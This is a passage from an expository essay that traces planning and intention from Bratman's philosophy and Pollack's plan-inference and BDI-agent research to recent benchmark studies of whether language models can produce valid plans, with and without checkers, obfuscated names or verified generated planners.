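These critics mostly ask why coherence matters. *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, the abstract that defines planning as simulation, instead challenges Bratman's description of how planning works. The programme for the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's 2026 conference lists it as a talk by David Barack and Daniel Burnston on 1 July. In June 2026, Burnston's profile in the PhilPeople directory listed no published version, but it did list a related 2014 paper, *Why we may not find intentions in the brain*, which argues that the processes that start and control actions are too changeable and context-sensitive to match the usual idea of an intention.

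According to Barack and Burnston, Bratman claims that forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation, and that it makes a person switch from thinking about ends to thinking about means. They reject both claims because they think simulation selects means and ends together and an intention forms no earlier than the planning.

The objection about order depends largely on the word "planning". Barack and Burnston describe planning as "deliberation via simulation". Bratman agrees that people deliberate before they form an intention, but he holds that they fill in the plan afterwards. A courier who imagines both routes on Monday and chooses the bridge has planned in Barack and Burnston's sense and deliberated in Bratman's. Bratman also thinks that some deliberation continues after an intention is formed. Once the courier has decided which road to take, the courier has to decide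 where to get fuel, and may well do so by simulating again.

The objection about means and ends is stronger, since it would be rash to settle on a delivery without considering whether a road leads there. But Bratman's theory doesn't require people to choose ends before they consider any means. It requires only that they can settle an end while leaving some of the means open, as he did with his flight. He also notes that someone who reconsiders an intention may have to trace out the means to the alternatives.

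Barack and Burnston's own account seems to allow for partial plans. They say that simulation can work at different levels of detail, from deciding to get a drink down to choosing the angle of the arm, because an agent can group small movements into larger units. A person who simulates in large units and then decides has a partial plan, with the small movements left for later.

The multi-stage choice tasks they cite, such as the two-step task, don't settle the matter either. Even if these tasks reliably detected simulation, which is disputed, they would provide little evidence about commitment. A two-step trial ends after two choices, so the participant has almost nothing to decide in advance, and nobody else needs to know what they will choose.

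A more direct rival appeared at the same conference. Thor Grünbaum's *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2026) discusses what it takes to pursue one goal over a long period, such as spending half a day assembling furniture. Grünbaum notes that some researchers think this is just a series of decisions, each about what to do right away. If they are right, the courier's Monday decision has no authority on Tuesday, and the courier drives to the bridge only because it still looks like the best option.

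A delay of 17 minutes could distinguish the two views. The bridge would then take 27 minutes and the ring road 25, so a courier who simulated both routes again at the depot would switch, assuming the simulation took no time or effort. Bratman's courier would keep to the bridge. The test would be less decisive if simulation took time, because a reinforcement-learning agent can count that time against recalculating and, like Bratman's courier, may do better to keep to its earlier choice. But an agent that does this has adopted Bratman's first reason for deciding in advance. Testing the second reason would still require a different experiment, in which the courier has promised the customer a 9:10 delivery and the researchers see whether the promise affects which routes the courier considers.

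## Knowing a recipe and having a plan

Computer scientists took up Bratman's theory in the 1980s. One of them, Martha Pollack, was working on systems that answer questions about email. She found that such a system often cannot give a helpful answer unless it can tell that the person asking has a plan and that the plan will not work.

### Six conditions for having a plan

*A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers* (Pollack, 1986) describes someone who wants to know how Kathy is feeling and believes she is in hospital. Their plan is to find the hospital's number, call it, ask for Kathy's room and say "How are you doing?" Kathy has already gone home, so a book of correct instructions would not contain this plan, but the caller still has it.

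Pollack took the distinction between a plan as recipe and a plan as attitude from Bratman. Programs such as STRIPS and NOAH deal with recipes. But inferring another person's plan means working out what they have in mind, and they may be wrong about what their actions will do. Pollack's analysis, which she defended again in a 1990 chapter called *Plans as Complex Mental Attitudes*, therefore defines having a plan by the planner's beliefs and intentions. An agent has a plan to achieve an aim by performing certain acts if the agent

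1. believes that he or she can perform each act
2. believes that performing the acts will achieve the aim
3. believes that each act plays a role in the plan
4. intends to perform each act
5. intends to perform them as a way of achieving the aim
6. intends each act to play a role in the plan.

Kathy's friend meets all six conditions. The third and sixth exclude acts that merely accompany the plan, such as making tea during the call. The fifth excludes people who intend the acts for some other reason. For example, someone who types a delete command only to test the keyboard may know that it will delete a message, but deleting the message is not their reason for typing it.

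One act can contribute to another in two ways. It generates the other act if doing the first is enough to do the second, as when a user deletes the current message by typing the delete command. It enables the other act if it only sets up the right circumstances for it. Typing a command that makes message 15 the current one enables the user to delete that message, but the user still has to type the delete command.

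Pollack's formal version covers only "simple plans", in which each act generates the next. The acts are α₁ to αₙ, where αₙ is the aim. The agent must believe that each αᵢ is possible and that doing it will generate αᵢ₊₁. The agent must also intend each αᵢ, and intend to do αᵢ₊₁ by doing αᵢ. If any of the beliefs is false, the plan is invalid, but under Pollack's definition the agent still has a plan. Classical AI treats an invalid plan as a wrong answer to a planning problem.

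### Recipes without plans, and plans without complete recipes

A mail user may know exactly how to delete every message but not want to. Such a user meets the first two conditions but none of those about intention, and so knows a recipe but has no plan.

Someone can also have a plan when much of the recipe is missing. Bratman and colleagues describe an agent who has decided to pick up a book at a shop, but not which way to go or which credit card to use. The gaps affect what else she can plan without contradiction. If she plans to spend all her cash at lunch, she can still plan to buy the book, but not to pay cash for it. The philosopher John Pollock gives a similar example of deciding to fly to Los Angeles before finding out when the flights leave.

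Martha Pollack's conditions do not fit these cases well. The second condition requires a belief that a particular set of acts will achieve the aim, and the woman has not yet settled on a set. Pollack acknowledges that her definition leaves out some issues about commitment over time, but she considers it sufficient for answering questions, where one can usually ignore changes in the world that would make the person reconsider. To cover partial plans, the condition would have to be weaker, perhaps requiring only that the woman believe she can work out the remaining steps in time.

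### Answering a question based on a mistake

Suppose a user wants to stop Tom from reading a mail file, and asks how to set the file's permissions so that only faculty members can read it. A literal answer would give the command. But if Tom is the system manager, the command will set the permissions and Tom will still be able to read the file, because permissions don't apply to the manager.

Earlier question-answering systems could not handle this properly because they used a single set of beliefs about actions for both the system and the user. In such a system, changing the permissions does not count as a way to stop the manager, so no correct recipe connects the user's question to the user's goal. Pollack's dissertation, *Inferring Domain Plans In Question-Answering*, argues that assuming shared beliefs often makes both the inference and the conversation fail.

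If the respondent keeps the two sets of beliefs apart, the helpful answer depends on where they differ:

| What the respondent believes | A helpful answer |
|---|---|
| The user's plan will work | Give the command |
| The setting is impossible | Say so, and suggest moving the file to a password-protected directory |
| The setting is possible but won't stop Tom | Give the command and explain why Tom can still read the file |
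| The setting is impossible and wouldn't stop Tom anyway | Explain both problems |

The respondent may also think that nothing can stop Tom. That makes three yes-or-no questions: whether the user can make the setting, whether it would stop Tom, and whether the user can stop Tom at all. Only one of the eight combinations of answers is contradictory, which is yes to the first two questions and no to the third.

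Some questions make so little sense that the respondent cannot identify a mistake to correct. Pollack imagines someone who asks how to stand on their head because they want to talk to Kathy. A natural reply is "Huh?" Yet this speaker seems to meet all six conditions, just like someone who asks for the hospital's number without knowing that Kathy has left. Both intend an act as a way of talking to Kathy and believe it will work.

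Pollack solves this by requiring the respondent to find a further belief that explains why the person expects the plan to work. The person who wants the hospital's number presumably believes that calling a place is a way of reaching anyone who is there, and that Kathy is at the hospital. The respondent can correct the second belief. The respondent can find no such explanation for standing on one's head.

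Two of Pollack's rules generate these explanations. Under one, the respondent assumes that the user shares the respondent's general knowledge but is wrong about the particular case. The user then knows that managers are exempt but not that Tom is the manager, so the useful reply is that Tom is the manager. Under the other, the respondent assumes that the user shares one of the respondent's beliefs about an action but is missing one of its conditions. The user then knows Tom's job but not the exemption, so the useful reply is that permissions don't apply to managers. If the user knows that Tom is an ordinary faculty member, neither rule helps, because letting only faculty members read the file would obviously let Tom read it.

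Pollack tested the model in a program called SPIRIT, which handled only a few key examples and could not determine which information was relevant. SPIRIT showed that a computer could carry out the reasoning, but not that the rules cover most of the mistakes people make. *Ascribing Plans to Agents*, a later paper by Konolige and Pollack, again treated plan recognition, or working out someone's plan, as attributing beliefs and intentions to them. Their system could represent arguments for preferring one attribution over another.

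The observer can be the one who is mistaken. In *Knowledge About Planning*, Horton and Hirst (1993) give a dialogue in which Ann asks where a computer science class meets. Bob tells her the room but adds that the class is full, and Ann replies that she teaches it. Her plan is sound. Bob correctly infers that she plans to go to the classroom, but wrongly thinks she plans to take the course. A system that corrects people's plans therefore also needs a way to discover when it has inferred the wrong plan.

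### A filter with an override

In the 1988 paper, Bratman, Pollack and David Israel set out a design for an agent that has plans of its own. It stores recipes in a plan library, which they regard as part of the agent's beliefs about which actions have which effects. The plans that the agent has adopted are in a separate store. Moving a recipe from one store to the other changes what the agent thinks about next:

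1. A means-end reasoner looks for gaps in the adopted plans and proposes ways to fill them. For a plan to read a certain book today, it might propose going to the library or to a bookshop.
2. An opportunity analyser proposes other options when something in the world changes.
3. A compatibility filter removes options that conflict with the adopted plans.
4. An override lets a conflicting option through if it meets certain conditions set in advance. The existing plan is then open to reconsideration.
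5. A deliberation process weighs the options that remain and adds its choice to the adopted plans.

The filter has to be much quicker than deliberation, or it would save no time. It might check only whether two activities overlap in time and place. A quick filter will make mistakes, and the paper calls it "leaky" if it lets through options that conflict with the agent's plans and "clogged" if it blocks options that are compatible with them.

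For a courier who has promised a delivery at 9:10, the filter would remove an offer of another job across town at the same time. The override might respond to a report that the bridge is shut, or to any delay of more than 20 minutes. The override serves the same function as the habits that, for Bratman, determine when people reconsider their plans.

Bratman and colleagues illustrate the override with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a video display by replacing its picture tube and brings a new tube. An agent is cautious when it reconsiders a plan because of a conflicting option, and bold when it doesn't.

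| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, because this is far cheaper |
| The old tube is repairable, and repairing it is slightly better | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, because the thinking costs more than it gains |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders and replaces it as planned | No, because nothing changes |
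| There is a spare tube on site, but it is worse than Rosie's | Carries on | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing the two would be easy | Carries on | No |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing the two would delay important work | Carries on | Yes |

As with the courier's traffic delays, no rule can be right in every case without requiring the thinking it is meant to save. A designer can only choose which mistakes will be more common. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should think again whenever there might be an alternative to replacing one. If any two tubes are much alike, Rosie should usually ignore the chance to use a different one.

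### Systems that choose from stored recipes

The 1988 paper specifies a belief-desire-intention architecture. According to Pollock, the first one implemented was Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky's Procedural Reasoning System, described in 1987. The system stores its current beliefs, its goals, a library of plans, and the plans it has selected to carry out. When it has a goal to achieve or an event to respond to, an interpreter searches the library for a suitable plan and adds it to the selected plans. A step in a plan may itself be a goal, and the system can wait until it reaches that step before selecting a way to achieve it.

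The system can therefore begin acting on a partial plan. Bratman and colleagues contrast this with planners such as NOAH, which also used partial plans, but only as a step toward producing a complete one.

These systems often select a recipe that a programmer has written instead of constructing a new one. For example, a delivery program might have one recipe for crossing the river by the bridge and another for using the ring road. If the bridge is shut, it can select the second and commit to it. If both roads are shut and a ferry is running, it has no recipe to select. A classical planner with a description of the ferry could find a route that uses it, but would not be committed to following that route.

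So a program can have something like a plan as attitude without planning in the classical sense, much as a tourist can adopt a walk from a guidebook. Its library also resembles Schoppers's store of ready-made reactions, but a chosen recipe stays in force and affects later choices, whereas a program with a table of reactions only needs to consult it again at each moment.

Some systems reason about intentions without working from a library. *Eva* (Cohen and Galescu, 2023) describes a collaborative planning-based dialogue system of the same name, which has no script for its conversations. The system infers what users are trying to do, checks for obstacles, and plans its own actions, including what to say. It combines Pollack's kind of plan recognition with constructing new plans.

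### When an agent may drop a goal

An adopted plan needs some rule about when the agent can give it up. Philip Cohen, one of Eva's designers, had worked on this question much earlier with Hector Levesque. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, define commitment by the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. Their central idea is a persistent goal, which Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, set out in logical symbols. In a simpler notation, the definition is:

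PG(φ) = C(later φ) ∧ B(not φ) ∧ [(B(φ) ∨ B(never φ)) before not C(later φ)]

Here φ is what the agent wants to be true, C marks what the agent has chosen, B marks what it believes, and ∧ means "and". "Later φ" means that φ is false now but will be true at some point. The three parts of the definition are, in order, that the agent has chosen to bring about φ, that it believes φ is not yet true, and that it will not give up the goal until it believes either that φ is true or that φ never will be.

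If φ is that the customer has the parcel, the courier has to keep the goal until he believes that the parcel has arrived or that delivery is impossible. This is too strict if the customer cancels the order, since the courier could still deliver the parcel and so would have to keep the goal. Cohen and Levesque deal with such cases by allowing an agent to hold an intention relative to other beliefs and goals. The courier's goal can depend on the belief that the customer still wants the parcel, and he can drop the goal when he no longer believes this.

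On this account, to intend an action is to have a persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing that one was about to do it. Because of the belief condition, doing it by accident does not achieve the goal.

Munindar Singh objected that this definition makes it impossible to do the same thing intentionally twice in a row. Suppose a courier rings a doorbell, gets no answer and wants to ring again. To have a persistent goal, the courier must believe that the goal has not yet been achieved. But the goal is to have just rung the bell, and the courier believes that has already happened. So under this definition the second ring can't be intentional, which is absurd.

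Creel and colleagues reply by tying the intended action to an outcome. The courier intends to ring the bell and thereby bring someone to the door. The first ring did not do that, so the courier can intend the second. An action can also be intended again after it succeeds. A lumberjack who swings an axe twice intends a deeper cut the second time. The drawback of this reply is that nobody can intend an action purely for its own sake, which Creel and colleagues accept. Someone humming the same note twice for pleasure would be a harder case for them.

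Other researchers objected to building intention out of goals and beliefs. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), Anand Rao and Georgeff say that intention cannot be reduced to belief and desire, and they give it equal status with both, which is closer to Bratman's own view. They describe different types of agent by varying how long each of these attitudes persists.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

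In *Introducing The Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) built a simulation to study how much commitment is useful, which neither a filter nor a logical definition shows. A robot moves around a grid with obstacles and scores points by filling holes with tiles. Objects appear and disappear unpredictably, so a hole may vanish while the robot is on its way there, or a better one may open nearby. Researchers can set how quickly this happens and how readily the robot reconsiders.

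*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified version to compare bold agents, which finish a plan before reconsidering, with cautious ones, which reconsider at every opportunity. It found that an agent's effectiveness depended on both how committed it was to its plans and how fast the world changed. Later researchers often summarise the result as a rule that bold agents do better in slowly changing worlds and cautious agents in fast-changing ones.

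In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack (1994) repeated and extended the experiment in a richer Tileworld. The original version gave the agent little to deliberate about, because every goal was to fill a hole and how the agent filled it did not affect the score. In the new version, a tile that matched the shape of the hole earned more points. The agent also had to keep itself supplied with fuel, and carrying several tiles at once used more fuel.

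The experiment compared 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing a plan, while the least committed interrupted itself to consider every change it noticed. Each combination had 51 trials, for a total of 7,854. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, where a tick is the time the agent takes to move one unit of distance.

Pollack measured effectiveness as a normalised score, which ranged from roughly 0.65 down to almost zero. Both agents did very badly in the fastest world. The most committed agent had the higher average score at every rate, by about 0.1 at most, and the difference was statistically significant at all 11 rates except the slowest and the fastest. Beyond a certain level of commitment, making an agent more committed brought no further improvement.

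The advantage of commitment first grew as the world sped up, then shrank. In a slow world there are few new options to filter out, and the agent usually has time to consider them. As changes become more frequent, considering every one leaves less time to act, so the agent does better by ignoring some. But in a very fast world the agent completes a smaller share of the possible tasks, which makes each missed opportunity matter more.

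Commitment became less valuable at high speeds, but it never became a disadvantage within the range Pollack tested, so these results do not support the rule that cautious agents do better in fast worlds. Whether caution eventually does better probably depends on how long the agent takes to think and how much better its new plan is likely to be. Pollack expected the same two influences to operate elsewhere, with the peak in a different place.

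Tileworld was deliberately artificial. Its single agent had no one to coordinate with, so the experiments bear only on the first of Bratman's two reasons for deciding in advance, which is that thinking takes time.

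## Success or guarantees as the test of language models

In Tileworld, Pollack judged an agent by its score, whatever went on inside it. Researchers usually test language models the same way, by giving them planning problems and counting the valid plans. They disagree about the results partly because they can answer only some questions about planning from this count.

Suppose a language model gives the courier a list of turns. The simplest test is whether the list is valid, meaning that it leads to the customer. A more demanding test is whether the system guarantees valid plans, so that the courier never has to check them. Neither test shows whether the model worked out the route or recalled it from its training data. A model could work out every route and still be wrong about one delivery in 100, so its plans would need checking. A database of correct routes would pass both tests just by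 looking up the answer.

### The 2024 case against language models

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argued that language models cannot plan or check plans by themselves. The group had tested models on problems like those in the International Planning Competition and checked the answers with planning software. On average, about 12% of the plans from GPT-4, the best model tested, could be carried out and reached the goal.

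The group also tested later models on PlanBench, its own collection of planning problems. The table shows how many of 600 blocks-world problems each model solved without seeing a worked example. The obfuscated version used misleading words instead of meaningless strings.

| Model | Ordinary names | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 241 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 213 | 0 |
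| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 205 | 0 |

Obfuscating names does not affect a classical planner, which uses them only as labels. Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were probably retrieving something close to plans they had seen rather than planning. The collapse in performance does show that these models depended heavily on familiar names.

The group explained other researchers' reported successes by distinguishing planning knowledge from an executable plan. Planning knowledge covers what each action requires and changes, and the usual outline of a task. Turning it into an executable plan requires making the steps fit together. A model's output might correctly list that a courier has to fill the tank, load the parcel and cross the bridge, yet send the van across the bridge with an empty tank to reach a petrol station. The Sussman anomaly is a difficulty of this kind.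 Such clashes go unnoticed in a "wedding plan" that no one tries to carry out. When the group relaxed its test problems so that actions no longer interfered with one another, the models did better.

The group tested whether GPT-4 could improve its answers by criticising them. The task was graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Checking a colouring, like checking a plan, is much easier than finding one, but GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. Criticising its own answers made its results worse, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and went on to wrong ones. The group reported similar results for planning.

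This part of the case has since weakened. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports gains from self-criticism on blocks-world problems, including obfuscated ones. Theory also gives a reason to expect self-checking to work in some domains. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) asked whether transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can check longer plans after learning to check short ones.

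They proved that it can, under a formal model of training, if every action in the domain always changes the facts listed as its effects. Each fact then alternates between true and false, so the network can find its current value by counting the actions that switched it on and off. In other domains, counting may not be enough. Suppose a plan adds a red ball to an empty bag, adds another, and then removes all the red balls. Two additions minus one removal leaves one, but the bag has no red balls. The network instead has to find the last action that affected the fact, and transformers tend not to do this reliably on sequences longer than those they trained on. Counting is enough in many standard planning domains.

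### Adding a checker

Kambhampati and colleagues did think language models could help with planning. In their proposal, called LLM-Modulo, a model suggests a plan and separate programs check it. If the plan fails, the model tries again with feedback, which can range from a bare "try again" to a list of every error. The model can also help write the description of the actions that the checking programs rely on, which a human expert corrects once for each domain.

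In the group's tests, up to 15 rounds of feedback raised success in the blocks world to 82%. Success reached 70% in a domain about transporting packages but only about 10% in the obfuscated blocks world, where the model rarely suggested a plausible plan.

Such a system outputs only plans that the checker has accepted, so if the checker is sound, the whole system is sound, however unreliable the model. This guarantee applies only to the world as described, so a courier's plan could still fail if the map does not show that a road is closed. The checker also does not make the system complete, because it can only accept or reject what the model suggests.

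How well the system does depends on how often the model suggests a valid plan. If each try is independent and has probability p of being valid, the chance of at least one valid plan in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that one try is valid | Chance of a valid plan in 20 tries | Average number of tries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 92% | about 8 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 1,000 |

At 0.1%, the system would need more than 2,500 tries to reach the 92% that it reaches in 20 tries at 12%.

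The first row overstates GPT-4's chances over repeated tries, because the 12% is an average over many problems. If the chance were 24% on half of the problems and zero on the rest, the average would still be 12%, but 20 tries at each problem would solve just under half of them, and further tries would add almost nothing. Tries that use feedback are not independent, though, and good feedback can make later tries more likely to succeed.

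If all 20 tries fail, the courier can't tell whether no route exists or the model missed one. If a forward search examines every reachable state without reaching the goal, no plan exists. Passing the model's failures to a complete classical planner would make the combined system complete, but the guarantee would come from the classical planner.

### Language models against competition planners

Success rates were low in 2024 but have since risen. Corrêa and colleagues compared newer models with leading planning programs on 360 tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. They generated new tasks so that the models could not have seen the answers, and checked every plan with VAL, a standard validation program. Each model had one try per task and no tools. Its prompt contained the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common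 mistakes. The planning programs had 30 minutes per task.

These tasks were much harder than PlanBench's, whose blocks-world problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The new tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans exceeded 1,000 steps. The table gives each system's coverage, the number of tasks for which it found a valid plan. Obfuscation here meant replacing every name with a random string.

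| System | Ordinary names | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planning program) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar had each won a track of the 2023 competition, so this is strong evidence that a language model can find valid plans for hard problems. The models also produced several valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one with 1,729 steps.

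Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead comes from two domains with repetitive solutions. In Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches, Gemini solved 44 tasks to Scorpion Maidu's 23. In Spanner, where a worker collects spanners and tightens nuts, it solved all 45 to Scorpion Maidu's 30. In the other six domains together, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks to Gemini's 156, so a different choice of domains could have reversed the ranking.

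The language models also need far more computing resources. The planning programs used a single processor core and typically took seconds on the tasks they solved. DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of specialised memory, while each planning program had a limit of 8 GiB. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models use several orders of magnitude more energy.

Results for some later models are mixed. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on four sets of PlanBench problems, two of them obfuscated. Gemini 3 Flash solved at least 96% of each set. GPT-5.4 solved between 7% and 49% of each set by itself, but at least 90% when it wrote a PDDL description and a classical planner found the plan.

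GPT-5.4's low scores should be read with caution. GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model, averaged 77% on the same sets, so something in the set-up may have lowered GPT-5.4's scores, such as how much reasoning it did before answering. Another reason for caution is that a language model graded the answers by comparing them with a reference plan. This is a poor substitute for a validator, since a correct plan can differ from the reference.

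### What obfuscation can show

A model that produces valid plans for newly generated tasks cannot simply have remembered the answers, though it may have remembered a method. Corrêa and colleagues report that Gemini's written reasoning on the blocks world often follows the rule "put everything on the table, then build", which needs no search.

Obfuscation should make a remembered method harder to use, but a model may still recognise the domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning showed that it regularly recognised four of the eight domains from their structure. For example, it identified a puzzle about pushing things around a grid as Sokoban. It never recognised the other four domains.

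If recognition explained Gemini's success, obfuscation should have hurt it much more in the four domains it did not recognise. Its total fell by seven in both groups, from 141 to 134 in the domains it did not recognise and from 104 to 97 in the four it did. This is good evidence against the idea that Gemini only recalls methods by recognising the domain. But the two groups differ in other ways, and a model's written reasoning may not include everything that influences its answer.

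A large drop after obfuscation is also hard to interpret. Katz and colleagues warn that uninformative or misleading names can confuse a language model, so obfuscated problems may not be a reliable test of its planning. A model might be able to plan but mix up which string means what.

*Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) supports this concern. In one domain, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 60% of obfuscated problems. When the researchers had it first translate the strange names back into meaningful ones, it solved 98%. The model could evidently solve most of the problems it had failed, though the translation may have worked by making a familiar domain recognizable.

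*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) reports an experiment that gradually renamed the terms in blocks-world problems. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% when every name was new, although the renaming did not change the shortest plans. The model always attempted an answer, but more of its actions were badly written or impossible in the situation.

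Obfuscated problems also take more reasoning. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), the open model QwQ-32B typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning to solve an obfuscated blocks-world problem, far more than for an ordinary one. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reasoned for longer on obfuscated tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Results on obfuscated problems therefore depend partly on how many tokens a model can use for reasoning.

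A small drop in performance after obfuscation is therefore more informative than a large one. Gemini's small drop shows that it doesn't depend on meaningful names, whereas a large drop could come from confusion, too little time to reason or reliance on recall.

### Whether success is enough

Katz and colleagues want researchers to compare planners that offer the same guarantees. They also set out the strongest argument against this demand, under the heading "Utility beats guarantees". The argument is that many practical systems have no guarantees of their own but work well with a checker, so researchers should judge a system by how often it succeeds within a given budget, provided they also report its failures and the resources it uses.

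They accept this argument when the model has a reasonable chance of suggesting a valid plan, but they object that valid plans can become extremely rare as problems grow. Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the plan. A 20-step plan would be valid 36% of the time, but a 200-step plan only about once in 28,500 tries. They therefore want researchers to report how many suggestions the checker rejected, and to use new problems so that overlap with the training data can't explain the successes.

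The objection was strong against GPT-4 but is weaker against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 68% of the competition-style tasks on its first try. Gemini also produced valid plans of more than 200 steps, which suggests that its errors accumulate far more slowly than in this example. For a courier who needs any working route, a model like this with a sound checker may be good enough, if the cost is acceptable.

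Guarantees matter more when a mistake is hard to detect, such as a plan that is longer than necessary. In its optimal track, the International Planning Competition disqualifies any program that returns one, because the organisers cannot rely on checking each answer and have to trust the method. Corrêa and colleagues tested only whether plans were valid, and say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plans.

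The checker also has to be independent, and its checks have to be complete. Katz and colleagues have seen systems whose checks were part of the code for a particular task and might not detect a forbidden action in a plan.

A second objection is that many people use language models for tasks too vague for such tests. Someone may ask for a plan for a relaxing weekend in a city without listing every possible action or defining "relaxing". Requiring a formally valid plan could penalise a system that people find useful. Katz and colleagues reply that such tasks fall outside standard planning until someone defines a precise version, with a way to check the answers.

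Requiring precisely stated problems is sensible in research, since otherwise nobody can say what a system got wrong. Its proponents are particularly wary of using language models as judges or to write test problems. In an early version of one benchmark, the action "get-pop", which meant getting a soda, became "get population of an object". But the rule doesn't help someone planning a weekend trip much, because a precise statement of the problem may leave out what the traveller cares about.

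Kambhampati and colleagues propose a more useful compromise, in which separate programs check the requirements that have a definite answer, such as the budget, and a language model may judge style and preference. The system can then guarantee that a trip stays within budget, but not that the weekend will be relaxing. On a travel-planning benchmark where GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded less than 1% of the time, adding such checks raised the success rate about sixfold.

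### Models that write planners

A language model can also write a program that finds the plans. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) recommend this approach because people can test the program once and then run it on many problems with little computation, without calling the model again. Two later projects also had the model prove that its programs work.

Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol to write one program for each of 13 domains that would solve every problem in it. In the Spanner domain, the strategy is to pick up every spanner on the way to the gate and use a different one on each nut. The model also had to write a proof in Lean, a language in which a small, trusted program checks each proof. It succeeded in 12 domains. Each proof shows that the program is sound and complete for every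 problem that meets conditions the researchers supplied, such as all the usable spanners being on the path to the gate.

*LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to help find shortest plans. The model wrote a heuristic for each domain, with a proof that it never overestimates the number of remaining steps. An ordinary A* search then used the heuristic to find the plans.

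One of these heuristics is for a lift that takes passengers to their floors. If W passengers are waiting, R are riding, and the lift still has to visit F other floors, the estimate is

2W + R + F

A waiting passenger has to get in and out, a riding passenger only has to get out, and each floor the lift still has to visit takes at least one move. Suppose the lift is on floor 1 with a passenger for floor 3, and someone on floor 2 also wants to go to floor 3. The estimate is 2 steps for the waiting passenger, 1 for the riding passenger and 2 for the floors, which makes 5. The shortest plan also takes five steps: go to floor 2, let the second passenger in, go to floor 3, let one passenger out, and let the other out. The proof that the estimate is never too high shows that it is zero at the goal and that no single action lowers it by more than one.

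GPT-5.6 Sol produced a heuristic with a checked proof for each of the 13 domains in the experiment. With these heuristics, LeanPlan solved 281 of 900 competition tasks, against 221 for Scorpion, a leading program for finding shortest plans. In three new domains that had not been public, LeanPlan solved 67 of 270 tasks, against 51 for Scorpion.

So a model that offers no guarantees itself can produce a planner that offers them, because checking a proof, like checking a plan, is easier than finding one. However, these results apply to the programs and don't show how well GPT-5.6 Sol would do if it had to write each plan itself.

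### Two abilities behind one score

Even a reliable count of successes can combine results from tasks that require different abilities. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, a July 2026 study, tested 11 open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about planning problems, split equally among eight kinds of task. Some tasks were local, such as listing the actions possible now or saying what an action would change. Others concerned the whole problem, such as judging what is reachable or finding a landmark, a fact that must hold at some point in every successful plan.

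The researchers tested whether one underlying ability could explain the pattern of right and wrong answers, and found that two explained it better. In their statistical model, the chance of a correct answer is the chance of success on the first ability multiplied by the chance of success on the second. If a language model has a 95% chance on one and a 10% chance on the other for a given question, its chance of answering correctly is 9.5%. Perfecting the stronger ability would raise this only to 10%.

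Larger models and longer reasoning improved judgments about single actions and their effects, but brought little or no improvement in reasoning about what is reachable. On the hardest task, which asked about actions that can or cannot become possible, models answered about 3% of questions correctly when they had to supply the answer themselves. They did far better when they could choose from a list, so a multiple-choice test would have hidden the weakness.

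The researchers suspected that the models could use a full list of reachable states but not produce one. When they gave such information to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, its accuracy rose from 57% to 70% on questions about reachable states, but only from 7% to 10% on the hardest task, and it fell slightly on landmarks. The lack of a list therefore explains only part of the difficulty.

Two differences could explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on long plans despite this finding. The study included no proprietary models, and larger models may have overcome the weakness. Its eight tasks also differ from the long-plan test because none requires writing a whole plan. A single route is enough to show that the courier can reach the customer, but showing that a place is unreachable, or that every route uses the bridge, requires ruling out every alternative. A model with a good method for finding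 one plan could succeed on long plans without being able to do that.

The models sometimes answered wrongly even when the relevant information was present in the network. The researchers trained probes to predict from the Qwen3.5 models' internal activity whether a proposed answer was correct. The probes were right 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the models' own stated judgements.

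## Looking inside language models for represented goals

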